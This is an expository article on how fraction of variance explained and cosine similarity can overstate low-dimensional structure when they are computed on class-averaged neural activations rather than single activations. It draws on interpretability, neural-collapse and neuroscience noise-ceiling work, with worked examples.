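# Variance Explained and Cosine Similarity as Tests of Low-Dimensional Structure in Neural Activations, for Class Averages and Single Activations

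## Activations, class means and the two measures

Neural networks turn each input into long lists of numbers, or vectors. Researchers who study how a network represents something look for simple patterns in these vectors, such as a line, a circle, or a few directions that account for most of the variation. They usually use two scores to argue that such a pattern fits. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares the pattern's errors with the spread of the data. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. A perfect score is 1 on either measure, but the meaning of a high score depends on which vectors were used, and in much of this research the vectors are averages.

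Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text of fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains. They averaged the model's internal vectors at an early layer separately for each character count from 1 to 150, and found that six directions captured 95% of the variation among the 150 averages.

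That 95% applies only to the averages. On any one input the model has a single vector, which also carries information about the current word, the topic, the grammar and much else that mostly cancels out when averaged over many tokens. The same six directions might capture nearly all of that vector or very little of it, and the 95% would be the same either way. The score is usually lower for single vectors than for averages.

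### Activations and their averages

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one input position. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers, which have a vector called the residual stream at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. The vector has 768 numbers in the small model Pythia-160M and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B.

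A class is a set of activations that share a label, such as all the tokens at which the current line is 42 characters long. The class mean is the average of those activations. It gives the position of the class but not its spread, so a tight cluster and a diffuse cloud can have the same mean. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) had to treat position and spread separately when they trained a model to have tidier internal geometry. One term of their training objective pulls each class mean towards a target position, and another controls how far single activations lie from their class mean.

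A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions. For example, a flat sheet through the middle of a room is a two-dimensional subspace of the room. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the orthogonal directions along which a set of vectors varies most, in descending order of variance. Gurnee and colleagues ran PCA on their 150 class means and kept the top six components. A vector's reconstruction from a subspace is its projection, the point in the subspace nearest to the vector.

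### Fraction of variance explained

Write xᵢ for the activations, x̂ᵢ for the reconstruction of each one, and x̄ for the overall mean. Then

FVE = 1 − Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

The top of the fraction is the total squared error, and the bottom is the total squared distance of the data from their mean. The result is called the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and FVE is one minus FVU. This version is pooled, because it adds up all the errors before dividing, and centred, because it measures spread from the overall mean. Some researchers instead compute a ratio for each activation and average the ratios, which can give a different number. The 95% for character counts is an FVE in which the xᵢ are the class means and the x̂ᵢ are their projections onto six dimensions.

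An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction does no better than guessing the overall mean every time. A negative FVE means it does worse, and FVE has no lower limit.

Negative FVEs occur in practice. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the image activations of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. An SAE is a network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and this one left an FVU of 0.22. After they fine-tuned CLIP to classify photographs, the same SAE had an FVU of 1.28 on the new activations, which is an FVE of −0.28.

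The main text of that paper describes an FVU above 1 as worse than a "zero-vector baseline". The formula in its appendix, however, uses the mean as the baseline, and the mean is a harder guess to beat. For N activations,

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² + N‖x̄‖²

so guessing zero always costs at least as much as guessing the mean, and costs far more when the data sit a long way from the origin. A reconstruction with an FVU of 1.28 still beats the zero vector whenever the squared length of the mean exceeds 28% of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean).

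Using the zero vector as the reference can also give a high score to a guess that explains nothing about how inputs differ. Suppose the squared length of the overall mean is four times the variance. Guessing the mean for every input then scores 0 against the mean and 0.8 against the zero vector. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) used both references. It trained its autoencoders on an error relative to each activation's own squared length, which is the zero-vector reference, and evaluated them with the pooled, centred formula above.

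Pooling has a side effect of its own. Directions with a lot of variance count for a lot, and sometimes one direction has nearly all of it. In several language models a few tokens take enormous values in a few coordinates, and the first principal component then runs along those outliers. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split the score accordingly. If w is the share of variance along the first component,

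FVU (total) = w × FVU (first component) + (1 − w) × FVU (everything else)

Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. The variance outside that component is only about 1/890 of the total, and a third of that is about 0.04%. The 99.96% figure is correct, but it mostly measures how well the SAEs reconstruct the direction of the first component.

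### Cosine similarity

For two vectors x and y,

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where x·y is the dot product: multiply matching coordinates and add up the results. The value runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for opposite vectors. You (2025), in *Semantics at an Angle*, traces its popularity to document search in the 1970s, where a long document and a short one on the same subject ought to count as similar. Dividing by the lengths achieves that. It also throws the lengths away.

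There is a decent argument that ignoring length loses little in a language model. Naihin and Stambler (2026) point out in *Size Doesn't Matter* that most modern transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer's components read it, so the input to those components carries direction but almost no information about the original length. When they swapped the directions of activations between random pairs of tokens, the model's output distribution changed 219 times as much as when they swapped the lengths.

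An activation's length still matters. Layers add to the residual stream at its full scale, so the same addition changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. Naihin and Stambler also found an exception in their own tests, where single SAE features identified the sentiment of a text better when the SAE's detection rule kept the full effect of length.

A shared offset is a more serious problem for cosine. If every activation is the sum of one large common vector and a small individual part, they all point in nearly the same direction from the origin, whatever their individual parts are. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, compare this to stars in a distant galaxy, which look close together from Earth however far apart they are. The remedy is centring, or subtracting the overall mean from every vector before measuring.

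They sorted activations from Pythia-160M into clusters and compared the cluster centres with one another. The average cosine between pairs of centres was 0.362 before centring and 0.002 after it. The average has to be close to zero after centring, because vectors measured from their own mean roughly cancel. The 0.362 is the informative figure, because it shows how much similarity came from the offset alone.

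Centring here means subtracting each coordinate's average over inputs. One can also subtract each input's average over coordinates, and *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) shows that the two operations give different values for a representation's dimensionality.

### How the two measures relate

For one vector and one direction there is an exact link. Take a vector x and a direction at angle θ to it, and choose whatever length along that direction gives the best reconstruction. The best choice is the projection of x, with length ‖x‖ cos θ. By Pythagoras the squared error is ‖x‖² sin² θ, and so

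share of squared length captured = cos² θ

A cosine of 0.9 therefore corresponds to a share of 81%, a cosine of 0.7 to 49% and a cosine of 0.3 to 9%. Each cosine is larger than its share, so reporting the cosine makes the result look better. The share is calculated relative to the zero vector. If x is an activation measured from the overall mean, the share matches the centred definition of FVE for that one activation.

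The link depends on choosing the best length, and actual reconstructions arrive with a length already attached. Let s be the length of the reconstruction divided by the length of x. Expanding the squared error gives

share captured = 2s cos θ − s²

This share is largest at s = cos θ, where it equals cos² θ. When the two lengths are equal, s is 1 and the share drops to 2 cos θ − 1. At a cosine of 0.5, the share is then 0, though the same direction at its best length would capture a quarter. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the equal-length case, rescaling both vectors first so that the mean squared error is exactly 2(1 − cos θ).

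If a reconstruction points in the same direction as the original vector, cos θ = 1 whatever its length. The variance explained is 0 if the reconstruction is twice as long as the original, and −3 if it is three times as long.

Cosine also becomes less sensitive to error size once errors are large. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (2026) shows that when the error is at right angles to the original vector and r times as long, the cosine is 1/√(1 + r²). Increasing the error from five to ten times the vector's length therefore quadruples the squared error but lowers the cosine only from 0.20 to 0.10.

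For example, suppose a network produces only two activations, (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their mean is (10, 0), and they differ only in the second coordinate. We can compare three ways of reconstructing them.

| Reconstruction | FVE | Same formula, zero vector as reference | Cosine | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) both times | 0 | 0.990 | 0.995 | undefined |
| (20, 2) and (20, −2) | −100 | 0 | 1 | 0.196 |
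| (10, ½) and (10, −½) | 0.75 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1 |

The FVE column is easy to check by hand. Each activation lies at distance 1 from the mean, so the denominator is 2. The doubled reconstruction differs from each activation by a vector of squared length 101, so the total squared error is 202 and the FVE is 1 − 202/2 = −100. The half-height reconstruction differs from each activation by ½, so the total squared error is 0.5 and the FVE is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

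Plain cosine ranks the doubled reconstruction first, while FVE ranks it last by a huge margin. Guessing the mean also gives a plain cosine of 0.995, even though that guess cannot distinguish the two activations. Centring, which here means subtracting the mean of the data, (10, 0), from both activations and reconstructions, shows both problems. The doubled reconstruction's cosine drops to 0.196, and the mean guess becomes the zero vector, which has no direction. The half-height reconstruction now has a perfect cosine even though it misses a quarter of the variance, because its only remaining error is in length.

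Length errors this large also occur outside toy examples. Naihin and Stambler found that, on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, a standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times too long and its FVE was −184. They report an overall FVE of 0.77 for the same kind of SAE. With errors that large, an FVE pooled over the same tokens could not be 0.77, so they must have averaged differently or used a different set of tokens.

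Ognev and colleagues found a related failure when they used one language model's code to reconstruct another model's activations. The FVE was 0.602 with a step that matched the magnitude of the code to the target model, and −42.096 without it. Errors in length probably explain most of that drop, but the models' reconstructions of their own activations also became much worse, so removing the step damaged more than scale.

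### Both measures side by side

Some papers report both numbers, so readers can see how far the single-vector rule applies to averages. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) reports both for SAEs on two language models, and the table below uses its results for BatchTopK, a standard SAE design. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports both for AlphaEarth and Tessera, two sets of vectors that summarise satellite data.

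| Vectors | Source | FVE | Mean cosine | Mean cosine, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Luo and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Luo and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| AlphaEarth | *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Tessera | *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* | 0.92 | 0.95–0.96 | 0.90–0.92 |

The squared cosine is close to the FVE for the satellite vectors but not for the language models, where it is sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Gemma's FVE is lower than its squared cosine, which would be expected if the activations share an offset. Reconstructing the offset raises an uncentred cosine but does not raise the FVE. Reconstructions of the wrong length would also make the FVE lower than the squared cosine.

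Pythia's FVE is higher than its squared cosine, probably because the SAE does best on tokens far from the mean. Pooled FVE gives those tokens more weight, whereas a mean cosine counts every token equally. The two averages alone are not enough to confirm this explanation.

Luo and colleagues use the variance of the error in the numerator, where the pooled formula uses the squared error. The two formulas agree when the errors average to zero. Otherwise, the variance leaves out the average error, so a reconstruction that missed every activation by the same vector would get a perfect score of 1.

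## Why an explanation of class means explains less of each activation

An explanation fitted to class means can account for differences between classes, but not for differences among activations in the same class. In language models, these within-class differences usually make up most of the variance. The explanation's FVE is therefore lower for single activations than for class means, and a short calculation gives the size of the drop.

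As a running example, suppose a network's activations have a total variance of 100, of which 10 comes from differences between class means, so the between-class share b is 0.10. Suppose also that an explanation of the class means has an FVE of 0.95. A share of 0.10 is realistic. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports shares between about 0.09 and 0.21 in 13 of 14 language models, with the next token as the class.

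### Splitting the variance

Write m_c for the mean of class c. An activation xᵢ in that class differs from the overall mean x̄ by

xᵢ − x̄ = (xᵢ − m_c) + (m_c − x̄)

The first bracket is the activation's distance from its own class mean, and the second is the class mean's distance from the overall mean. Squaring the length of the sum gives the two squared lengths plus twice the dot product of the brackets. Within one class the second bracket never changes, while the first brackets add up to zero, because deviations from an average always cancel. The dot products therefore disappear once they are added up, leaving

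Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − m_c‖² + Σ_c N_c ‖m_c − x̄‖²

where N_c is the number of activations in class c. Statisticians call this the law of total variance. The left side is the total, the first term on the right is the within-class part, and the last term is the between-class part. Dividing by the number of activations gives 100 = 90 + 10 in the example.

A typical activation lies about √90 ≈ 9.5 from its class mean, while a typical class mean lies √10 ≈ 3.2 from the overall mean.

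The split holds for classes of any shape, including overlapping ones. It weights each class by its frequency, whereas PCA on a plain list of class means weights all classes equally. This can change the FVE a lot. For example, suppose four classes have means at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and an explanation keeps only the first coordinate. With equal weights, the variance of the class means is 4.5 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second, so the FVE is 0.90. If each of the last two classes is nine times as common as each of the first two, weighting by frequency makes both variances 0.9 and the FVE 0.50.

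### Predicting each activation from its label

An explanation of class means can "transfer" to single activations in three senses. In the strictest sense, the explanation is unchanged, and every activation in class c gets the same reconstruction r_c, which is the explanation's approximation of the class mean. For character counts, every token at which the line is 42 characters long would get the same vector.

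The algebra above works with r_c in place of x̄:

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − r_c‖² = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − m_c‖² + Σ_c N_c ‖m_c − r_c‖²

The first term is the whole within-class variance, 90 in the example. The second is the explanation's error on the class means. With a class-level FVE of 0.95, that error is 5% of 10, or 0.5. The total error is 90.5 and the FVE on single activations is 1 − 90.5/100 = 0.095. In general,

FVE(single) = b × FVE(class)

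This is exact if both FVEs are pooled and centred and the class-level FVE weights classes by frequency. It also holds for bad explanations, so a class-level FVE of −2 becomes −0.2 for single activations.

The proportional drop from 0.95 to 0.095 therefore depends only on b, so an explanation with a class-level FVE of 0.50 also loses nine tenths of its score. An explanation that uses only the label cannot score higher than b. Even the exact class means score only 0.10, because such an explanation must give the same prediction for every activation with a given label.

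### The same example in cosines

Now let the reconstruction be the exact class means, and compare them with the single activations by cosine. To pool the cosine, treat all the centred activations as one long vector and all the centred reconstructions as another. The within-class parts cancel in the dot product, which averages 10 per activation. The squared lengths average 100 and 10. The pooled centred cosine is therefore

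10 / √(100 × 10) = √0.10 ≈ 0.32

Its square is the FVE of 0.10, as in the rule for one vector and its projection.

Without centring, both the activations and their reconstructions include the overall mean. If its squared length is 900, the average dot product becomes 910 and the average squared lengths become 1,000 and 910, so the raw cosine is √0.91 ≈ 0.954. Guessing the overall mean every time gives √0.90 ≈ 0.949, so using the exact class means adds about 0.005. The same reconstruction has an FVE of 0.10, a centred cosine of 0.32 and a raw cosine of 0.95. The raw cosine matches the explanation's class-level FVE only by coincidence.

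Two single activations from the same class are less alike than an activation and its class mean. Their centred cosine, pooled over many random pairs, is b (0.10) rather than its square root. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) derives both results for brain scans. Two recordings of the response to one image have a correlation equal to the signal's share of the variance. A noise-free prediction and a recording have a correlation equal to the square root of that share, because only the recording contains noise.

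### Projecting onto the class-mean subspace

A looser form of transfer keeps only the directions. The researcher finds a subspace from the class means, usually by PCA, and projects each activation onto it. The reconstruction now varies within a class because it depends on the activation as well as the explanation.

The law of total variance applies inside the subspace just as it does in the full space. If F is the share of between-class variance that lies inside the subspace, and g is the share of within-class variance that does,

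FVE = b·F + (1 − b)·g

Suppose the subspace has 6 of 4,096 dimensions and the within-class variance spreads equally in all directions. Then g = 6/4,096 ≈ 0.0015, and the FVE is 0.095 + 0.9 × 0.0015 ≈ 0.096, barely more than the 0.095 that comes from differences between class means.

But b and F do not limit g. With b at 0.10 and F at 0.95, the FVE can be anything from 0.095 to 0.995. Equal spread is also a poor description of trained networks. Delisle and Tan measured the share of variance along the first principal component at each layer of Pythia-160M, using 65,705 activations. The share was 5% at the embedding, 21% at layer 1, about 93% at layers 3 to 5 and 45% at layer 10. In randomly initialised copies of the model it was 4–5% at every layer, still far more than the 0.13% that equal spread over 768 dimensions would give. At layers 3 to 5, any subspace that contains this one direction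 captures at least about 93% of the variance of single activations, whether or not the direction is related to the classes. A subspace at right angles to it captures at most about 7%.

The share of within-class variance that lies along the class-mean directions can be higher or lower than chance would predict. *Structure is in the zoom* (2026) found a higher share in recordings of neurons. Projecting out the seven directions spanned by the centred class means left linear classifiers no better than always naming the most common class. It also removed structure from the fluctuations within classes, while removing seven random directions had much less effect. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes the opposite pattern in networks that learn from unlabelled images, where within-class variance can be large overall but small along the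 lines between class means.

A subspace can have a low FVE for single activations and still separate the classes well. In the equal-spread example, the six dimensions contain 9.5 units of between-class variance and only about 0.13 units of within-class variance. Differences between classes make up 98.6% of the variance inside the subspace, so a researcher could often read the class from a single activation, even though the subspace captures under 10% of that activation's variance. If the projection had scored 0.60 instead, g would be about 0.56, and the subspace would contain about 50 units of within-class variance beside the same 9.5 units of between-class variance. Class differences would then make up only 16% of the variance inside the subspace, so the class would be harder to read despite the higher FVE.

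A projection score should therefore be reported with g. It also helps to know the highest score any subspace of that dimension could reach, which is the share of variance captured by the same number of principal components computed on the single activations.

### Refitting the explanation to each activation

The loosest way to transfer an explanation from class means to single activations is to keep its parts and fit new coefficients for each activation. If the parts are a few fixed directions and the coefficients are free, the best fit is the projection onto their span, and the score is the same as before. Refitting is a separate test when the explanation is something other than a flat subspace.

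Another test reconstructs each activation as the nearest point on a curve that lies in the six-dimensional subspace and passes through the class reconstructions r_c. This point is at least as close to the activation as the r_c for its class, and no closer than the activation's projection onto the subspace. This test's FVE therefore lies between those obtained with r_c and with the projection.

| Test | Fixed in advance | Taken from the single activation | FVE in the example |
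|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the label | One vector per class | Nothing but its label | 0.095 |
| Nearest point on a curve | The curve | One position along it | 0.095–0.096 |
| Projection | Six directions | Six coordinates | 0.096 |

The three agree here only because g is tiny. With a large g, they could differ widely, and the refitted score would be hard to interpret. For example, if a token is at character 42, the nearest point on a character-count curve might be the point for 97. The reconstruction would still have a high FVE but the wrong count.

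Refitting also explains more because it can choose among many directions. In 4,096 dimensions, one fixed direction captures on average 1/4,096 of a random vector's squared length, while the best of 16,384 random directions captures about 17 times as much. With free coefficients, 4,096 independent directions fit any data perfectly.

### How averaging raises the score

Between single activations and full class means there is a middle ground, where each data point is the average of n activations from one class. Averaging leaves the between-class variance at 10. If the activations are independent draws from the class, it divides the within-class variance by n. The explainable share, meaning the highest FVE that a prediction from the label can reach, becomes

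b / (b + (1 − b)/n)

| Activations per average | Variance of the averages | Explainable share | FVE of the 0.95 explanation | Centred cosine with the exact class means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 19 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 10.09 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The network and the explanation are the same in every row. To bring the explainable share up to 0.95 takes 171 activations per average.

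The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published this formula in 1910 to show how much more reliable a test becomes when it has more questions. If one question has reliability b, a test of n similar questions has reliability nb/(1 + (n − 1)b), which is the expression above rearranged. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) applies the same reasoning to cosines between estimated directions.

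The assumption that activations are independent is weak, because tokens from one document share a topic and a style, and averaging over them does not remove these shared effects. If 5% of the within-class variance is common to all the activations in an average, 4.5 units of variance remain however large n is, and the explainable share cannot rise above 10/14.5, or 0.69.

Small samples cause a second problem, because averaging only a few activations leaves some within-class variance in the class means, where it looks like a difference between classes. With 10 activations per class, the class means in the sample have a variance of about 19, of which 9 is within-class variance, so computing b directly from the sample would give 0.19 instead of 0.10. If labels were assigned at random, the expected value of b for K classes and N total activations would be (K − 1)/(N − 1). For 150 classes of 10,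 that is 149/1,499, or about 0.10.

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, for example, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b play games in which it sampled four buttons over 15 rounds and then guessed which one was biased. To suppress what they call "game-level noise", they averaged activations across games for each combination of round and choice before running PCA. This left 64 averages at each level of reasoning effort. The top four components captured about 64% of the variance in these averages at low effort and 61% at high effort. They also projected an example game onto these components for display, but the percentages describe only the averages.

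With 50 games at each level, each average combined 12 or 13 games. If b were 0.10 here, the explainable share would be 0.58, and differences between individual games would still account for over 40% of the variance among the averages. The actual b could be quite different, and without knowing it we cannot convert the 61–64% into a score for single games.

### Trial averages and noise ceilings in neuroscience

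Neuroscientists faced this problem first, because a neuron's response to the same image or sound varies from one presentation to the next. *Statistical Neuroscience in the Single Trial Limit* (Williams and Linderman, 2021) says they usually start by repeating each condition many times and averaging over the repetitions, or trials. It calls such averages "incomplete (and potentially misleading)" summaries of the data.

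A model that predicts the response from the stimulus has the same limitation as a prediction from the label. *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* (Schoppe, Harper and colleagues, 2016) points out that a model can describe the relation between stimulus and response perfectly and still appear to perform poorly, because the standard scores also count variation that the stimulus does not control. *The Representation of Prediction Error in Auditory Cortex* reports such a case, in which the errors the researchers expected the brain to compute affected the neurons' responses but often explained only a small fraction of the variance. To correct for this, the researchers compared the explained variance with the explainable variance alone, an approach they credit to Sahani and Linden.

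The explainable fraction of a neuron's variance corresponds directly to b. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* calculates this fraction by subtracting the average variance across repeats of the same image from the total variance of the neuron's responses, then dividing by the total. Its performance figures include only neurons for which the fraction exceeds 0.15, so a neuron with the worked example's 0.10 would be excluded.

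The highest score that any model could reach on such data is the noise ceiling. For correlations with the average of n trials, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give it as

√( σₛ² / (σₛ² + σ_η²/n) )

where σₛ² is the variance of the signal and σ_η² the variance of the noise. This is the square root of the explainable share above. With a signal of 10 and noise of 90 it gives 0.32 for one trial, and it approaches 1 as n grows.

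Dividing a score by its ceiling gives the fraction of the explainable variance that a model captures. In the worked example, this is 0.095/0.10 = 0.95, which equals the class-level FVE. Both 0.095 and 0.95 describe the same fit, but as fractions of different totals. A paper that reports only 0.95 has in effect divided by the ceiling without reporting how low the ceiling was.

Dividing by the ceiling gives a wrong score if the ceiling is wrong. Maier and colleagues cite earlier work showing that researchers often apply a ceiling meant for explained variance to correlations. In the example, that means dividing by 0.10 instead of the correct 0.32, which makes a model look about three times as good as it is. Maier and colleagues also find that each common method underestimates the ceiling in some settings, which inflates the corrected score too. This can happen, for example, when the trials come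 from people whose brains respond differently.

### Few classes guarantee a good fit

A high class-level FVE can also come from having few classes. Two points always lie on a line, and three on a plane. K centred class means span at most K − 1 dimensions, because their weighted sum is zero and so the last one follows from the others. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) gives the limit as the smaller of K − 1 and the number of dimensions in the activations. For ImageNet-1k, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, that is at most 999.

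With seven classes, six directions capture 100% of the variance among the class means in any network, trained or not. This is true even when the labels are meaningless. If we randomly assign 7,000 activations to seven classes of 1,000 each, the six-dimensional explanation still has a class-level FVE of 1. When it is used to predict single activations, its expected FVE is only 6/6,999, or about 0.0009, and even that reflects chance differences in the sample.

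The limit matters less when there are many more classes than directions. The 64 averages in the button game span up to 63 dimensions. If the variance were spread evenly among them, four components would capture only about 6% of it, so the reported 61–64% reflects real concentration. However, an even spread is an easy baseline to beat when the classes are ordered, as with rounds or character counts, because neighbouring means tend to be similar, which by itself concentrates the variance.

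Neuroscientists have made a version of this argument for a decade. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) notes that trial-averaged recordings are low-dimensional in almost every experiment with tightly controlled behaviour. It offers a theory in which the complexity of the task limits the dimensionality, so recording more neurons during the same simple task adds no dimensions. *How the brain might work* (2017) concludes that the low-dimensional signals observed in brains may be an artefact of overly simple tasks.

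*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reanalysed responses to 2,800 visual stimuli and estimated about 150 dimensions. When it used a random subset of 32 stimuli, the estimate for the same cells dropped to about 15. The paper found no sign that the activity was truly low-dimensional.

### What the unexplained part might be

Suppose there are many classes and the samples are large, but an explanation still scores 0.95 on class means and 0.095 on single activations. The missing 90% has at least three possible sources.

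The variance within a class might be noise. In the brain, noise is variation that does not repeat when the stimulus does. A language model produces the same activation every time for the same text, apart from rounding, so all of its within-class variance comes from differences in the input. That variance can be noise only in the sense that the model does not use it later.

The remaining variance within a class might be other information, such as the topic and grammar that a model needs to predict the next word. Abrahao argues more generally that within-class variance in language models is stored context. *Under the Mind's Hood*, a review of brain imaging, warns against assuming that variation between trials is noise, since it can predict how well people perform a task. Williams and Linderman list attention, movement and changes of strategy among the sources of this variation in animals.

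Within-class variance might also be large because the researcher chose the wrong classes. Suppose a model tracks how many characters remain before the end of the line, but a researcher sorts its activations by how many have already gone by, in texts of several widths. Each class then mixes tokens with different amounts of space left, so the within-class variance is large even though the model has a tidy representation of the remaining space. Splitting every class by line width would recover that quantity. If the split turned 30 of the 90 units of within-class variance into differences between the new classes, b would rise from 0.10 to 0.40. A rise in b does not by itself show that the new classes are better, because splitting can never lower b in a given sample, and classes of one activation each always give b = 1.

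All three cases can produce the same b, F and g. To tell them apart, a researcher has to examine the within-class part, for instance by testing on fresh data whether another label predicts it, or by changing it while the model runs and checking whether the output changes.

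## How variance divides among next-token classes

The between-class share b caps the score of any explanation that uses only the label. Abrahao measured b in July 2026 for 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with the next token as the class, so all positions where a text continues with "Paris" belong to one class, whatever came before. These classes correspond to the labels on which an image classifier trains, because language models train by predicting the next token.

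### Three levels of variance

Abrahao ran each model on WikiText-103, a collection of English Wikipedia articles, and took activations from the second-to-last layer. Abrahao then computed the class mean of each token and sorted the tokens into ten categories with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. The total variance is exactly the sum of the variance between categories, the variance between token means within each category, and the variance among activations in the same token's class.

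In all of the 14 models except GPT-2 XL, 4–12% of the variance comes from differences between categories, and another 4–13% from differences between tokens in the same category. The remaining 79–91% comes from differences among activations that precede the same token. Model size makes little difference to this split, even though the largest model has about a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest.

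The shares also change little when the analysis grows from about 500 token types to about 26,000. Adding classes can raise b by chance, but the larger analysis used 25.6 million positions, so random labels would give a b of only about 0.001.

### The ceiling for one model

Abrahao repeated the analysis on OLMo-2-1B, an open model not among the 14. Its developers released copies saved during training, which show how the shares change. The last column of the table gives b, the sum of the two between-class parts.

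| OLMo-2-1B | Between categories | Between tokens in a category | Within tokens | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| After about 1 billion tokens | 0.201 | 0.074 | 0.725 | 0.275 |
| End of the main training run | 0.108 | 0.089 | 0.803 | 0.197 |

In the last row, b is 0.197, so no explanation that uses only the next token can have an FVE above 0.197 on single activations. An explanation with a class-level FVE of 0.95 would have a single-activation FVE of 0.95 × 0.197 ≈ 0.187. Even the exact class means have a pooled centred cosine of only √0.197 ≈ 0.44.

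An explanation that distinguishes only the ten categories does worse. If it consists of the ten category means, it explains 100% of the variance among category means, 55% (0.108/0.197) of the variance among token means, and 11% of the variance among single activations. A paper could report any of these three numbers for the same ten vectors.

A high b does not indicate a good model. In OLMo-2-1B, b was higher after 1 billion tokens than at the end of training, after about 4 trillion. In the Pythia models, the category share peaked within the first 512 steps, then fell for thousands of steps while the models' predictions kept improving.

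### Neural collapse in image classifiers

In image classifiers, b can come close to 1. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven standard image datasets, continuing long after the networks made almost no mistakes on their training images. The last-layer activations of each class shrank towards their class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles between them, as wide as possible. The vectors the classifier uses to score each class lined up with these means, and the classifier came to choose the class with the nearest mean.

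Papyan and colleagues named this pattern neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, the within-class variance would be zero and b would be 1, so an explanation of class means would score exactly as well on single activations as on the means.

Collapse is nearly complete only on easy datasets. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide the typical distance between an activation and its class mean by the length of that mean. The ratio is about 0.00075 for the handwritten digits in MNIST and 0.33 for the photographs in ImageNet. Squaring the ImageNet ratio shows that within-class variance is roughly 11% of the squared length of a class mean.

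That figure does not determine b, because the class means may share an offset. With no offset, b would be about 0.90. It would fall to 0.20, the value for a language model, only if the offset made up about 97% of the class means' squared length.

Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on training images, and it may not extend to new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, showed collapse on its training images but not on test images.

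Earlier layers also keep a lot of within-class variation. *Intraclass clustering* (Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, 2021) trained more than 500 image classifiers and found that the ratio of variation within classes to variation across the whole dataset tended to grow with depth, then dropped sharply in the penultimate layer. Networks with higher ratios were also more accurate on new images. So even in a classifier, class means may describe single activations well only near the output.

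### Why next-token classes do not collapse

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions for neural collapse, and language modelling meets none of them. There should be at most one more class than the activations have dimensions, but vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens. Classes should be equally common, but some tokens are much more frequent than others. Near-identical inputs should share a label, but the same words can continue in several ways. Training should continue after the error reaches zero, but most language models are trained for only a few passes over their text.

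Ambiguity about the next token is enough on its own to prevent collapse. "Paris" is almost certain after "The capital of France is" but only one of hundreds of possibilities after "She spent the summer in". If both texts continue with "Paris", their activations belong to the same class. But identical last-layer activations would give identical probabilities, so a good model has to produce different activations for the two texts.

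Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, removed the ambiguity by training small transformers on artificial languages. In one language, each input named a specific colour and shape, such as "dark red" and "small circle", and had a single correct answer, such as "red circle". Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had similar activations, although the training labels did not favour this. With enough capacity and training, this similarity faded and the activations for the eight answers became more evenly separated, as in an image classifier.

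The category share ends differently in models trained on real text. In OLMo-2-1B, it fell from 0.201 to 0.083, rose to 0.124 and then fell to 0.108. It also partly recovered in four of the six Pythia models that Abrahao followed.

Wu and Papyan found partial collapse in language models trained on simple children's stories. Within-class variability was lower in larger models. However, their measure divides the variance by the fourth power of the distance between class means, while the standard measure divides by the square. Doubling the length of every activation would therefore cut their measure to a quarter without changing how much the classes overlap.

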